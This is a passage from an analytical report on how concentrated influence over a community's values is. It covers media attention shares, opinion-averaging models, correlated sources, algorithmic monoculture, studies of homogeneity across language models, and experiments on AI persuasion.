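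Kennedy and Prat extended the work to 36 countries with an online survey of more than 72,000 people in early 2017. In the average country, the most powerful organisation had about 12 per cent of attention, and in every country at least one had 8 per cent or more. If a quarter of voters were naive, each country would have an organisation able to move at least 1 per cent of the vote. Of the 88 organisations that ranked in some country's top three, 72 were mainly television broadcasters and only four were mainly internet companies. Facebook, one of those four, made the top three in 14 countries. In the United States it reached more people than News Corp, 52 per cent against 46, but its attention share was only 5.8 per cent against News Corp's 10.4, because Facebook's users followed more sources.

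The same survey shows that national totals can differ greatly from individual experience. Measured by attention, the United States had a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 317 on the 10,000-point scale, equivalent to about 32 equal organisations. The British figure was 1,268, or about eight. Both were below the 1,500 at which competition authorities then began to call an industry moderately concentrated. Yet the average American respondent had used between six and seven sources in the past week, and about one in eleven Americans and one in eight Britons surveyed had used one at most. The survey excluded anyone who had not followed the news in the past month, so the proportions in the whole population were probably higher.

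These results depend heavily on how the survey is done. Kennedy and Prat calculated the BBC's power as 34 points from the online survey but 65 from face-to-face interviews. News Corp's power in the United States was 12 points in the online survey and 22 in the older telephone one. People who answer online surveys report using more sources, which lowers every source's share. Most of the top rankings were the same with either method, but a regulator could not rely on the exact figures. The online survey also did not record how long people spent with each source, so an hour of television every evening counted the same as a glance at a website once a week.

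British regulators have used attention shares. In 2017, 21st Century Fox, a company controlled by Rupert Murdoch, tried to buy the broadcaster Sky. The European Commission found no threat to competition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which also had to consider the variety of news owners, estimated that Sky had about 6 per cent of the country's news attention and Murdoch's newspapers about 3 per cent. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it advised allowing the deal only if Fox gave up Sky News. The Commission's market review had missed the problem because newspapers and television channels hardly compete on price.

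For values, the attention share is more useful than the power index built on it. The index compares an election with the one that would have taken place under unbiased reporting, but there is no unbiased reporting on a question such as what a daughter owes her father. Someone would have to choose a baseline before measuring, even though the measurement was supposed to help with that choice. An attention share needs no baseline, and anyone could extend it from newspapers to priests, neighbours and chatbots by asking people about those too.

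### From attention to influence

Attention shares cover only what people see or hear first-hand. A resident who never watches the television drama about the care home may still hear about it at work. Two sources that get equal attention may also differ greatly in how much they change people's minds.

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model of indirect influence in 1974. Each person has an opinion, expressed as a number, and assigns everyone, including herself, a fixed weight for how much she trusts them. Each person's weights add up to 1. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions. If a chain of trust connects each person to every other, and the pattern of trust doesn't make opinions cycle, all the opinions settle on the same number.

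Jackson and Golub explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that that number is a weighted average of people's starting opinions. The weight on each person's opinion is her influence weight, which equals the sum of everyone's trust in her, with each person's trust multiplied by his own influence weight. Someone with a single listener can therefore have a lot of influence if that listener is the priest. If all trust is mutual and people trust all their contacts equally, a person's influence weight is her number of contacts divided by the total of everyone's contacts. A woman with 50 contacts, in a town where that total is 1,000, has an influence weight of 5 per cent.

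Their main theorem gives the condition under which such a population will find the truth. Suppose there is a true value, such as the number of beds in a care home, and everyone starts with an independent estimate that is right on average but contains some error. As the population grows, the final shared opinion approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. This is because individual errors cancel out in a large average unless one person's error keeps a fixed weight in it, however many others join.

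Most of this does not apply to values, since the residents' starting views on elder care are not independent estimates of a true answer. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a town with small influence weights will end up with good values. But its condition on those weights is still relevant. If the largest weight does not shrink as the population grows, one source's starting opinion keeps a fixed share in what everyone ends up thinking, even in a population of millions. This follows from the averaging, whether or not there is a true answer.

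An AI assistant can easily have such a weight. The following example is original to this report, not taken from Jackson and Golub. Each person gives weight *a* to a single AI assistant and spreads the rest evenly over the population. The assistant gives weight *b* to the population's average opinion, perhaps because its maker retrains it on what people write, and the rest to its own previous opinion.

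Call the population's average opinion *x* and the assistant's opinion *y*. After one round, the new values are:

- new *x* = (1 − *a*)*x* + *ay*
- new *y* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*

Working out *b* times the new *x* plus *a* times the new *y* gives *bx* + *ay* again, so this quantity never changes. At the end, when everyone shares one opinion *z*, the quantity equals (*a* + *b*)*z*. Therefore

*z* = (*b* × starting *x* + *a* × starting *y*) / (*a* + *b*)

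and the assistant's influence weight is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The size of the population does not appear in the formula.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, residents give 95 per cent of their trust to one another and only 5 per cent to the assistant, yet the assistant's influence weight is one half, as much as all the residents' combined. If residents start at 0 on a scale of approval for care homes and the assistant starts at 100, everyone ends at 50. This happens even in a town of 10,000, because the residents together give the assistant 500 units of trust and it gives them back only 0.05. Jackson and Golub's conditions for learning the truth exclude cases like this, in which a small group receives vastly more trust than it returns.

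How much the assistant listens matters as much as how much people listen to it. With *a* fixed at 0.05, its influence weight depends on *b* as follows:

| Weight the assistant gives to the population (*b*) | Assistant's influence weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 91% |
| 0 | 100% |

In the last row, the assistant's opinion never changes, and the whole population eventually adopts it, although each person gives the assistant only 5 per cent of her trust. A survey of attention would show 5 per cent in all four cases.

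If ten equal assistants share the same 5 per cent of trust, each has an influence weight of 5 per cent instead of 50, but together they still have half. The inverse Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from influence weights, rises from about 4 to about 40. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the ten assistants are independent or lean the same way, which the weights don't measure. If each resident had a personal assistant, every influence weight would shrink towards zero as the town grew, and the condition in Jackson and Golub's theorem would hold. But if one company made all the assistants and gave them the same outlook, that outlook would still supply half of the town's final opinion. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that errors are independent.

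The model is too simple to predict what would happen in a real town. Its influence weights describe an end state that takes time to reach. In the example with *a* and *b* both at 0.05, the residents have moved 5 points after one round and about 26 after seven, but the model doesn't specify whether a round lasts a week or a decade. It also doesn't allow people to change whom they trust or to disagree permanently, as real people can. Jackson and Golub cite experiments with three-person networks in which people learned fairly well in some circumstances but struggled with repeated observations and second-hand information. These results make fully rational learning in a large network unlikely, but they don't show that people average opinions with fixed weights. The example does show that a source with a small share of attention can have a very large share of influence, so a low attention share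 doesn't establish that influence is dispersed.

### Current data on AI

To apply these measures to AI, a researcher would want to know how each person divides their attention among assistants, people and other media, but the available figures measure something narrower.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. The claim counts only requests that cause ChatGPT to search the web, and the news report that carried it gave no source for the Google figure. The paper's own data come from a panel of American households that use desktop computers. The share visiting ChatGPT in a given month rose from 4.6 per cent in October 2024 to a peak of about 7.9 per cent by July 2025, while about 49 per cent used Google's search engine. These figures are more than a year old, leave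 out phones, and count a household that opened ChatGPT once in a month the same as one that used it all day. They also cannot show how concentrated the use of assistants is, because they compare ChatGPT with Google and not with rival assistants such as Claude or Gemini.

The same study measured how concentrated visits from each service were among websites. Across all households, the concentration index was 0.0191 for Google and 0.0055 for ChatGPT, a ratio of 3.47. These values correspond to effective numbers of about 52 and 180 equally visited sites. On its face, this looks good for dispersion, since Google sent people disproportionately to very large sites such as Reddit and Amazon, while ChatGPT sent relatively more to academic and reference sites.

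The advantage disappeared when Shi and colleagues compared the two services for the same household in the same week, with no overall difference in concentration. Among households that followed at least five links from each service in a week, visits from ChatGPT were more concentrated, and the gap was wider among those that followed at least ten. Different households probably used ChatGPT to reach different specialist sites. This is a real example of divided audiences, where the total looks diverse because people differ from one another, not because each person sees more.

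Even the household figures cover only the sites people go on to visit. People visited another site in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google searches. Some of the remaining ChatGPT sessions were probably abandoned, and the records must have missed some visits, but in many the user presumably read the answer and stopped there. Any influence those answers had came from one company's system, and the concentration of outgoing links does not measure it.

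It would help to know whether assistants displace other sources or add to them. In the same data, households that took up ChatGPT searched more in the first few weeks and then less. After about five months, their searches were down by about 39 per cent of their earlier average. Households chose when to start, so something else in their lives may have caused the change. A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Among households already using ChatGPT without an account, there was no detectable change in ordinary searching overall, but those that had searched little beforehand cut back by about 36 per cent. If lighter searchers also have fewer sources in general, which the study did not examine, then assistants may be displacing other sources among people who already have fewer of them.

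*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the industry behind the assistants. It uses a language model to extract business relationships, such as partnerships, investments and supply agreements, from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The inverse index was only about 27.6 for the 1,204 companies connected by relationships that involve AI models, and 18.4 for chips and computing power.

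These numbers count relationships, not revenue or users. A supply deal with a tiny start-up counts the same as one with Microsoft, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. Their search started from a list of 36 large model developers, and they take an effective number below 36 as a sign that the network is concentrated and their coverage good. But a search for documents about 36 companies will turn up relationships involving them, so a figure close to 36 may partly reflect the design of the search. They also report that concentration has been rising, but they say the inverse index rose along with the other measures, and a rise in the inverse index would mean less concentration.

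The supply-chain data are useful for tracing which models are behind the products people use, though they don't measure how much any company affects what people value. IBM, for example, has built OpenAI's models into the platform it uses for consulting, and ByteDance has had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. A survey of attention would count these companies as separate sources, even where the same model wrote the answers.

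## How to tell many independent sources from one source under many names

IBM and ByteDance are easy cases, because anyone who traces their supply deals will find that both use the same model. Tracing suppliers doesn't help when several companies have each built their own model and the models still have similar leanings.

Shared training data is the most obvious way that separate language models can amount to one source. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci's Nightmare*, argues that all large language models learn from different subsets of one stock of digitised writing. His blog supplied about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to C4, a widely used collection of web text in which Wikipedia is the second-largest contributor and *The New York Times* the fourth. Developers also use similar methods. Most adjust their models by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and raters who follow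 similar guidelines will reward similar answers. Some developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which can pass a slant from one company's product to another's. Even two companies with no data or methods in common may both discover that customers come back to an assistant that flatters them.

Human sources also share biases. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. So the fair comparison for AI systems is with how much the priest, the newspaper and the neighbours already had in common, not with a world of fully independent minds.

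### An effective number for correlated sources

Statisticians have a simple way to discount a count of sources for what the sources have in common. Suppose there are *n* sources, and each one's lean varies from question to question with variance *s*². If the sources are independent, their leans partly cancel out, and the average lean has variance *s*²/*n*.

If the sources are correlated, less cancels. The variance of their total is the sum of *n* variances, each *s*², and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, which average *rs*², where *r* is the average correlation between pairs of sources. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average lean:

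*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

An average of *m* independent sources would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five sources with an average correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 5/1.8, or about 2.8. Adding more sources soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

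| Average correlation | 5 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that every source has equal weight and that their leans vary equally. Unequal weights are easy to include if every pair of sources has the same correlation. The effective number is then 1/(*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)), where *H* is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the weights. With no correlation this is 1/*H*, which gave 2.4 for the town that gave 60 per cent of its attention to one television channel. If the town's four sources had a correlation of 0.2, the effective number would fall to 1.9, and at 0.8 it would be 1.1. Unequal variances are harder to include, because a source whose lean varies widely affects the average more than a steady one, and the calculation then needs every variance and covariance.

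The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of ten AI assistants that together held half of a town's influence. Replacing one assistant with ten raised the effective number from about 4 to about 40. If the ten have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, while the residents are independent of them and of each other, the effective number is only about 4.9, so almost all of the increase came from assuming that the ten assistants were independent.

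Sources with a low correlation can still have a common influence. Suppose five chatbots are all about 20 points more favourable to care homes than the residents are, and vary independently around that level. Their correlation would be zero, because correlation measures only whether they vary together. The formula would then give five independent sources, even though all five pushed the town in the same direction. Anyone using the formula should therefore also report the average lean, which again requires a baseline.

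### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even in ordinary conditions, though the farming comparison suggests it does harm only when something unusual happens.

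In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an outside vendor's ranking. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but both firms would receive the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. In the paper's example, the vendor ranks A first and C second, while Firm 1's evaluator ranks B first. If both firms use the vendor, they hire A and C. If Firm 1 uses its own evaluator, they hire A and B, which is a better result if B is a better candidate than C.

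Kleinberg and Raghavan use a committee with two posts to fill to show why a fresh ranking can help. The committee ranks the candidates and hires its first choice. It can then hire its second choice, or meet again the next day, rank everyone afresh and hire the highest-ranked person left. Under many common models of error, the second meeting gives a better result on average, because the committee does not repeat the first day's mistakes.

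A small example, not in their paper, shows how this traps the firms. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. For a firm's own evaluator, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The vendor is slightly more accurate, so each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5. The average value of the person a firm hires is then:

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the vendor |
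|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the vendor | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better using the vendor, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 1.236, although they would get 1.241 if each relied on its own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, for any accuracy of the firms' evaluators there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better without it.

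The loss in the example is less than half of 1 per cent. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) asked how large it could become with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (The Kleinberg of the earlier model is Jon.) They found that when no firm could gain by changing its choice of ranking, the total value of the people hired was always at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve.

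The proof compares the candidates hired in the best arrangement with those hired when each firm acts in its own interest. In the second case, when a firm's turn comes, the person it would hire in the best arrangement is either already taken or still available. If the people already taken account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, that value is not lost, because other firms have hired them. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available, and firms could on average get at least that much by switching to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least that well.

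The bound requires the rankings to be "stochastically consistent". Roughly, this means that if two candidates hold any two given places in a ranking, the better candidate must be at least as likely as the other to hold the higher one. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the general result as reassuring, and it does rule out disaster when the condition holds. But a guarantee of half the possible value still permits a serious loss, and they acknowledge that systematic bias, including the documented biases of language models, can violate the condition.

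### What carries over to values

These results don't apply directly to a town's values, because the models depend on some candidates being in fact better than others. Hedden and Raghavan call this an idealisation even for hiring. There is no agreed ranking of attitudes to elder care, so it makes no sense to say that a town has lost half the value of the best one.

Their main reply to critics of monoculture also fits hiring better than values. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that independent rankings beat a single shared ranking of equal accuracy. But a single ranking that averaged all the independent ones did best, because it used everyone's information in every decision. That is a good argument for using one well-made algorithm in hiring, but applying the same method to values would mean collecting the opinions of the priest, the nurses and the woman at number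 twelve, and giving everyone the average. The residents would then have only one source of influence, with nobody else in a position to check it.

Jobs also differ from attitudes because only one firm can hire each person. If two firms share a ranking, the second still has to hire someone further down the list, so some variety survives. But every resident can adopt the same view of care homes. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar observation about film awards, where every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

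They consider another objection to monoculture perhaps the most compelling, and it applies more readily to the town. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record and the better option has a run of bad luck, people may abandon it for good. If separate groups keep separate records, it is more likely that some group will stick with the better option long enough to find out that it is good. A town that hears about one badly run care home could give up on all of them, while a neighbouring town with a luckier start learns that they can work. People still have to be able to recognise a good result, and it is easier to judge a father's health than what his daughter owes him.

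The trap may carry over too. Each resident might sensibly choose the best available chatbot, and the town might end up with less variety than its residents would have wanted. This could happen even if there is no correct answer about elder care, as long as people care about the variety around them and no one can preserve it alone.

### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give similar responses to questions with many good answers. They selected 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time" or a request for a motto for a self-help page. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail, with 50 responses from each model to each request.

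To compare the responses, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives texts with related meanings similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Responses from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired responses fell between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise the same imaginary iPhone cases.

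Jiang and colleagues concluded that different models independently converge on similar ideas, and warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity. They mentioned shared data and training on synthetic text as possible causes, but said the cause still needs to be investigated.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that the random pairs were much too easy a comparison. A response about an invented religion has little in common with one about oxygen in the atmosphere. By that standard, any two people who answered the same question in the same language would look alike. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

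Schaeffer and colleagues looked at responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. They used the original responses from 43 of the models and separated the ideas once with a clustering method and once with labels from a language model. Pairs of responses with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence.

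An effect remained after this correction. In the original study, about 61 per cent of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 under a setting intended to increase variety, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But that figure comes from comparisons of each model with itself, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost exactly the typical score for different ideas.

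Another of the original measurements bears more directly on whether models can be told apart. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to one request, and found that the 50 most alike came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the figure would be 1 if each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, and about 22 if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. Eight indicates some overlap, but nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people with different outlooks.

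The whole case is weaker without a human comparison. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human responses to the same requests, so their results cannot show that models' responses are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Putting these similarities into the formula for the effective number would also be a mistake, because a similarity of 0.8 between two texts is a different quantity from a correlation of 0.8 between two sources' leans. Two essays can use almost the same words and reach opposite conclusions about care homes, and an embedding model may well score them as similar.

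### Looking at what the answers contain

One alternative is to classify what each response actually contains. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models, and used a language model to label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. A sculptor came next with 18.4 per cent, followed by a pickpocket and a weaver. (The figures add up to more than 100 because some responses contained several metaphors.)

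The effective number of comparisons, calculated from Shannon entropy, was 6.23, but much of that diversity came from 132 responses that listed several metaphors instead of settling on one. Most of those responses came from five of the models. Among the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85 per cent used the river. A person who asks for one metaphor will usually get the river, whichever company's model she uses.

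Jiang and colleagues had described two visible clusters of time metaphors, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled the original responses, they found that 90.2 per cent used the river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving. Many other comparisons were about as common as weaving or rarer. The river was therefore more dominant than the original description suggested, but the models did produce alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more original metaphors, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the responses they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

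Content labels would be more useful than embeddings for studying the town. A researcher could record whether each source recommends care at home, a care home or something else, what reason it gives, and who it considers responsible for the care. But labels can't explain why sources agree. When the models compare time to a river, for example, they might be faithfully reproducing a comparison people have made since Heraclitus.

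### Many cultures in one system

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values and included a human comparison. They told AI agents to answer as typical members of particular cultures and gave them 223 questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The study covered 19 cultures and 18 models from six families. The main experiments used five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand.

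The diversity score is the average distance between the agents' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. For the human comparison, Xu and colleagues used the most common answer in each country, which gave a score of 44.07. When one model played all five parts, every system scored lower, from 20.44 up to 36.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models did not reliably score higher than older ones from the same company.

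Agents could represent their own cultures fairly accurately and still be too similar to one another. Across the 18 models, how closely the agents matched their assigned cultures was almost uncorrelated with how much they differed among themselves. Checking each source separately would miss this, because the agents' small errors might all be towards the same middle position.

Mixing models across cultures removed only some of the sameness, which suggests that using a single model was not its main cause. Xu and colleagues calculated the result for all 1.89 million ways of assigning 18 models to five cultures. At the most diverse end, mixing added only 1.65 points, about a fifth of the distance to the human score. A more balanced mixture gained 3.18 points over a comparable single model, but from a lower starting point. Letting the agents see one another's answers reduced diversity by an average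 of 1.27 points after one round, and further rounds did not restore it.

These results support the suspicion that different brand names add less variety than they appear to, but they don't show what rival assistants value when they aren't asked to play a role. The human comparison is also imperfect, because it sets one sampled answer from a model against a population's majority answer. Xu and colleagues warn that this may affect how comparable the scores are. The survey answers date from 2017 to 2020 and represent only national majorities, so they leave out disagreements within each country. Part of the models' scores comes from random variation between answers, which suggests that the real gap is, if anything, larger.

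### One outlook from separate institutions

Even a town with no AI might have fewer independent sources than it seems to. Antonio Gramsci, the leader of the Italian Communist Party, asked why revolution had succeeded in Russia and failed in Italy. As Zuckerman explains, his answer was cultural hegemony. Schools, newspapers, the church and everyday social life reinforced one another until people saw the existing order as common sense. The institutions had different leaders and purposes, but together they taught people that inequality was how things should be.

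Competing influences can share an unexamined assumption, which is a serious objection to treating them as a sign of natural drift. One town argued for thirty years about whether a daughter should nurse her father or use a care home, and nobody asked about her brother. The sources were varied and often disagreed about care homes, but they may have acted as one source on who should do the caring. A survey about care homes would never have revealed this.

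Zuckerman thinks language models make such an outlook harder to change, because they build into software the assumptions of the people who wrote most of the internet. He notes that Elon Musk has struggled to make his company's model, Grok, agree with him. In an unreviewed preprint that Zuckerman describes, five models judged pairs of contradictory claims, and Grok agreed with the others on nearly all of them. But some of the claims were factual, such as whether the earth is thousands or billions of years old, and models could agree on those because the evidence is good. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of hegemony than it looks.

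The objection is also hard to refute, because someone who believes in a hidden common outlook can treat agreement as proof of it and dismiss disagreement as superficial. To be useful, the idea needs a test it could fail.

Researchers could test for a shared assumption by asking people from places where sons usually nurse their fathers what they find strange about the town's debate, then putting questions about those things to the priest, the newspaper and the chatbots. If the town's sources agree with one another far more than with the outsiders, they probably share an assumption. If they disagree about sons as much as they do about care homes, the objection fails on that point. This test would not reveal assumptions that the outsiders share too.

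Shared mistakes are another clue that sources have a common origin. If five sources give the same wrong number of beds for a care home, they probably got it from the same place, whereas agreement on the right number needs no such explanation. Values have no correct answers to check against, but people usually defend them with factual claims, and a pattern of identical errors in those claims would suggest that the values also have a common origin.

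The most direct test is to alter a suspected common cause and see which sources change. Zuckerman describes such an experiment on training text. A model trained on C4 showed a bias in favour of Jewish characters and against Muslim ones when asked, for example, which of two women was a bad driver. The gap was smaller in a model trained on *The New York Times* and disappeared in one trained on text from Al Jazeera. For rival assistants, a developer could train otherwise identical models on different text, or with different raters, and measure how far their advice on elder care diverged. That would also help to explain why three providers' models shifted users' values in the same direction. In the town, a researcher might have to wait for a chance event, such as the cannery closing, and see whether the sermons, the newspaper and the gossip all changed within the year. The researcher would still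 have to rule out that the people behind each source had independently noticed that the women were no longer at work.

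## What happens when sources of influence compete

Suppose the town passes those tests, so that its priest, newspaper and chatbots are largely independent and disagree about care homes. A resident who hears both sides may end up roughly where she began, because the opposing messages cancel out and keep any one source from moving her far. Over the years, competition also selects which ideas survive, because residents repeat some and stop repeating others. This selection shifts the town's values in a direction that depends on why residents repeat some ideas more than others.

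### Opposing messages to the same person

Political scientists have studied how competing influences cancel each other out mainly through research on framing. A frame presents an issue so that one consideration stands out. "Care homes keep old people safe" and "care homes take old people away from their families" may both be true, but a resident who hears only the first will probably give safety more weight.

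Many early framing experiments showed each participant a single frame, although people meet competing frames in ordinary politics. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing frames on adults and college students, using two issues, the management of urban growth and the right of an extremist group to hold a rally. They had first asked other people how persuasive various frames were, to distinguish strong frames from weak ones. On urban growth, for instance, preserving open space was a strong argument for controls, economic cost was a strong argument against them, and building a sense of community was a weak argument for them.

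In Chong and Druckman's study, some participants read frames from one side only, some read a balanced pair, and some read an unbalanced mixture. A strong frame moved opinion on its own, but two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. Repeating a weak frame had little effect, and weak frames did little to counter a strong one. Chong and Druckman concluded that a frame's strength matters more than how often people see it, and that competition changes framing effects without removing them.

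This is a problem for measuring dispersion by counting sources or adding up attention. If ten neighbours offer a weak argument against care homes and the television drama makes a strong case for them, residents may move towards the drama's view even though they spend more time with the neighbours. A strong frame may also be false, since the raters judged how persuasive a frame was. A false story about homes drugging their residents could easily score well.

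The order of messages matters too. In a later paper, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman again found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. The same sermon and the same episode could therefore lead the town to different views depending on which came last, and a source that can reach people on any day has an advantage over one that reaches them only on Sundays.

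*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022, *British Journal of Political Science*) is a meta-analysis of 138 framing experiments. Framing had a medium-sized effect on political attitudes overall, but the effect fell to *d* = 0.18 when there was a competing frame. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. At 0.18, the average person who saw the frame would be at about the 57th percentile of the comparison group.

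That is decent evidence that competing influences check each other, at least when the opposing message reaches people. But experiments with competing frames may differ from the others in their issues or participants, so competition may not explain the whole drop. The average also mixes balanced and unbalanced contests, so it reveals little about what happens when one side is much stronger. And the experiments measure opinions about public policy, often within minutes. A daughter's sense of what she owes her father has formed over decades, and one message, opposed or not, would probably change it less.

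### A stronger competitor

If the strength of sources matters more than their number, a single very persuasive source could upset the balance with only a modest share of attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether AI systems are such a source, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

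| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

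The last row compares the debaters with AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows use a pooled figure. In the same-experiment comparison, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

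The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the amount of persuasion correlated closely with the number of claims, more so than with the number of accurate claims. People's sense that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims, with a correlation of 0.05.

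Those findings weaken the case that rivals can check each other by exposing false claims. A rival has to find each false claim among the others and answer it, and a person typing 54 words at a time could not keep up with 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Listeners mostly fail to notice the false claims.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

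Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the attitude experiments, and 2,782 replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, so we can't tell from these results how an AI system would fare against a neighbour they had known for thirty years.

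By contrast, the earlier paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The two results may be compatible, because human persuaders in the later experiments had to compose every message on the spot, whereas the makers of a campaign video can revise it in advance and make it as dense as they like. If slow typing explains most of the AI's lead, AI systems may have a large advantage over people in live conversation but little or none over professional broadcasting, at least for a single exposure.

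Equal access to persuasive AI would not necessarily restore the balance. Suppose the cannery and the priest both use the best available system. Neither has a technological advantage, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company behind the system could still decide which positions it will argue for. Competition among users would then be fair, but influence would be concentrated in their supplier. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists against opponents who can afford professionals.

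### Private conversations and two-sided ones

Opposing messages cancel out only if they reach the same person, which is less likely when conversations are private. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared talking with an AI model to reading a 200-word message that a model had written in advance. Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52 per cent more so for GPT-4.5. For GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

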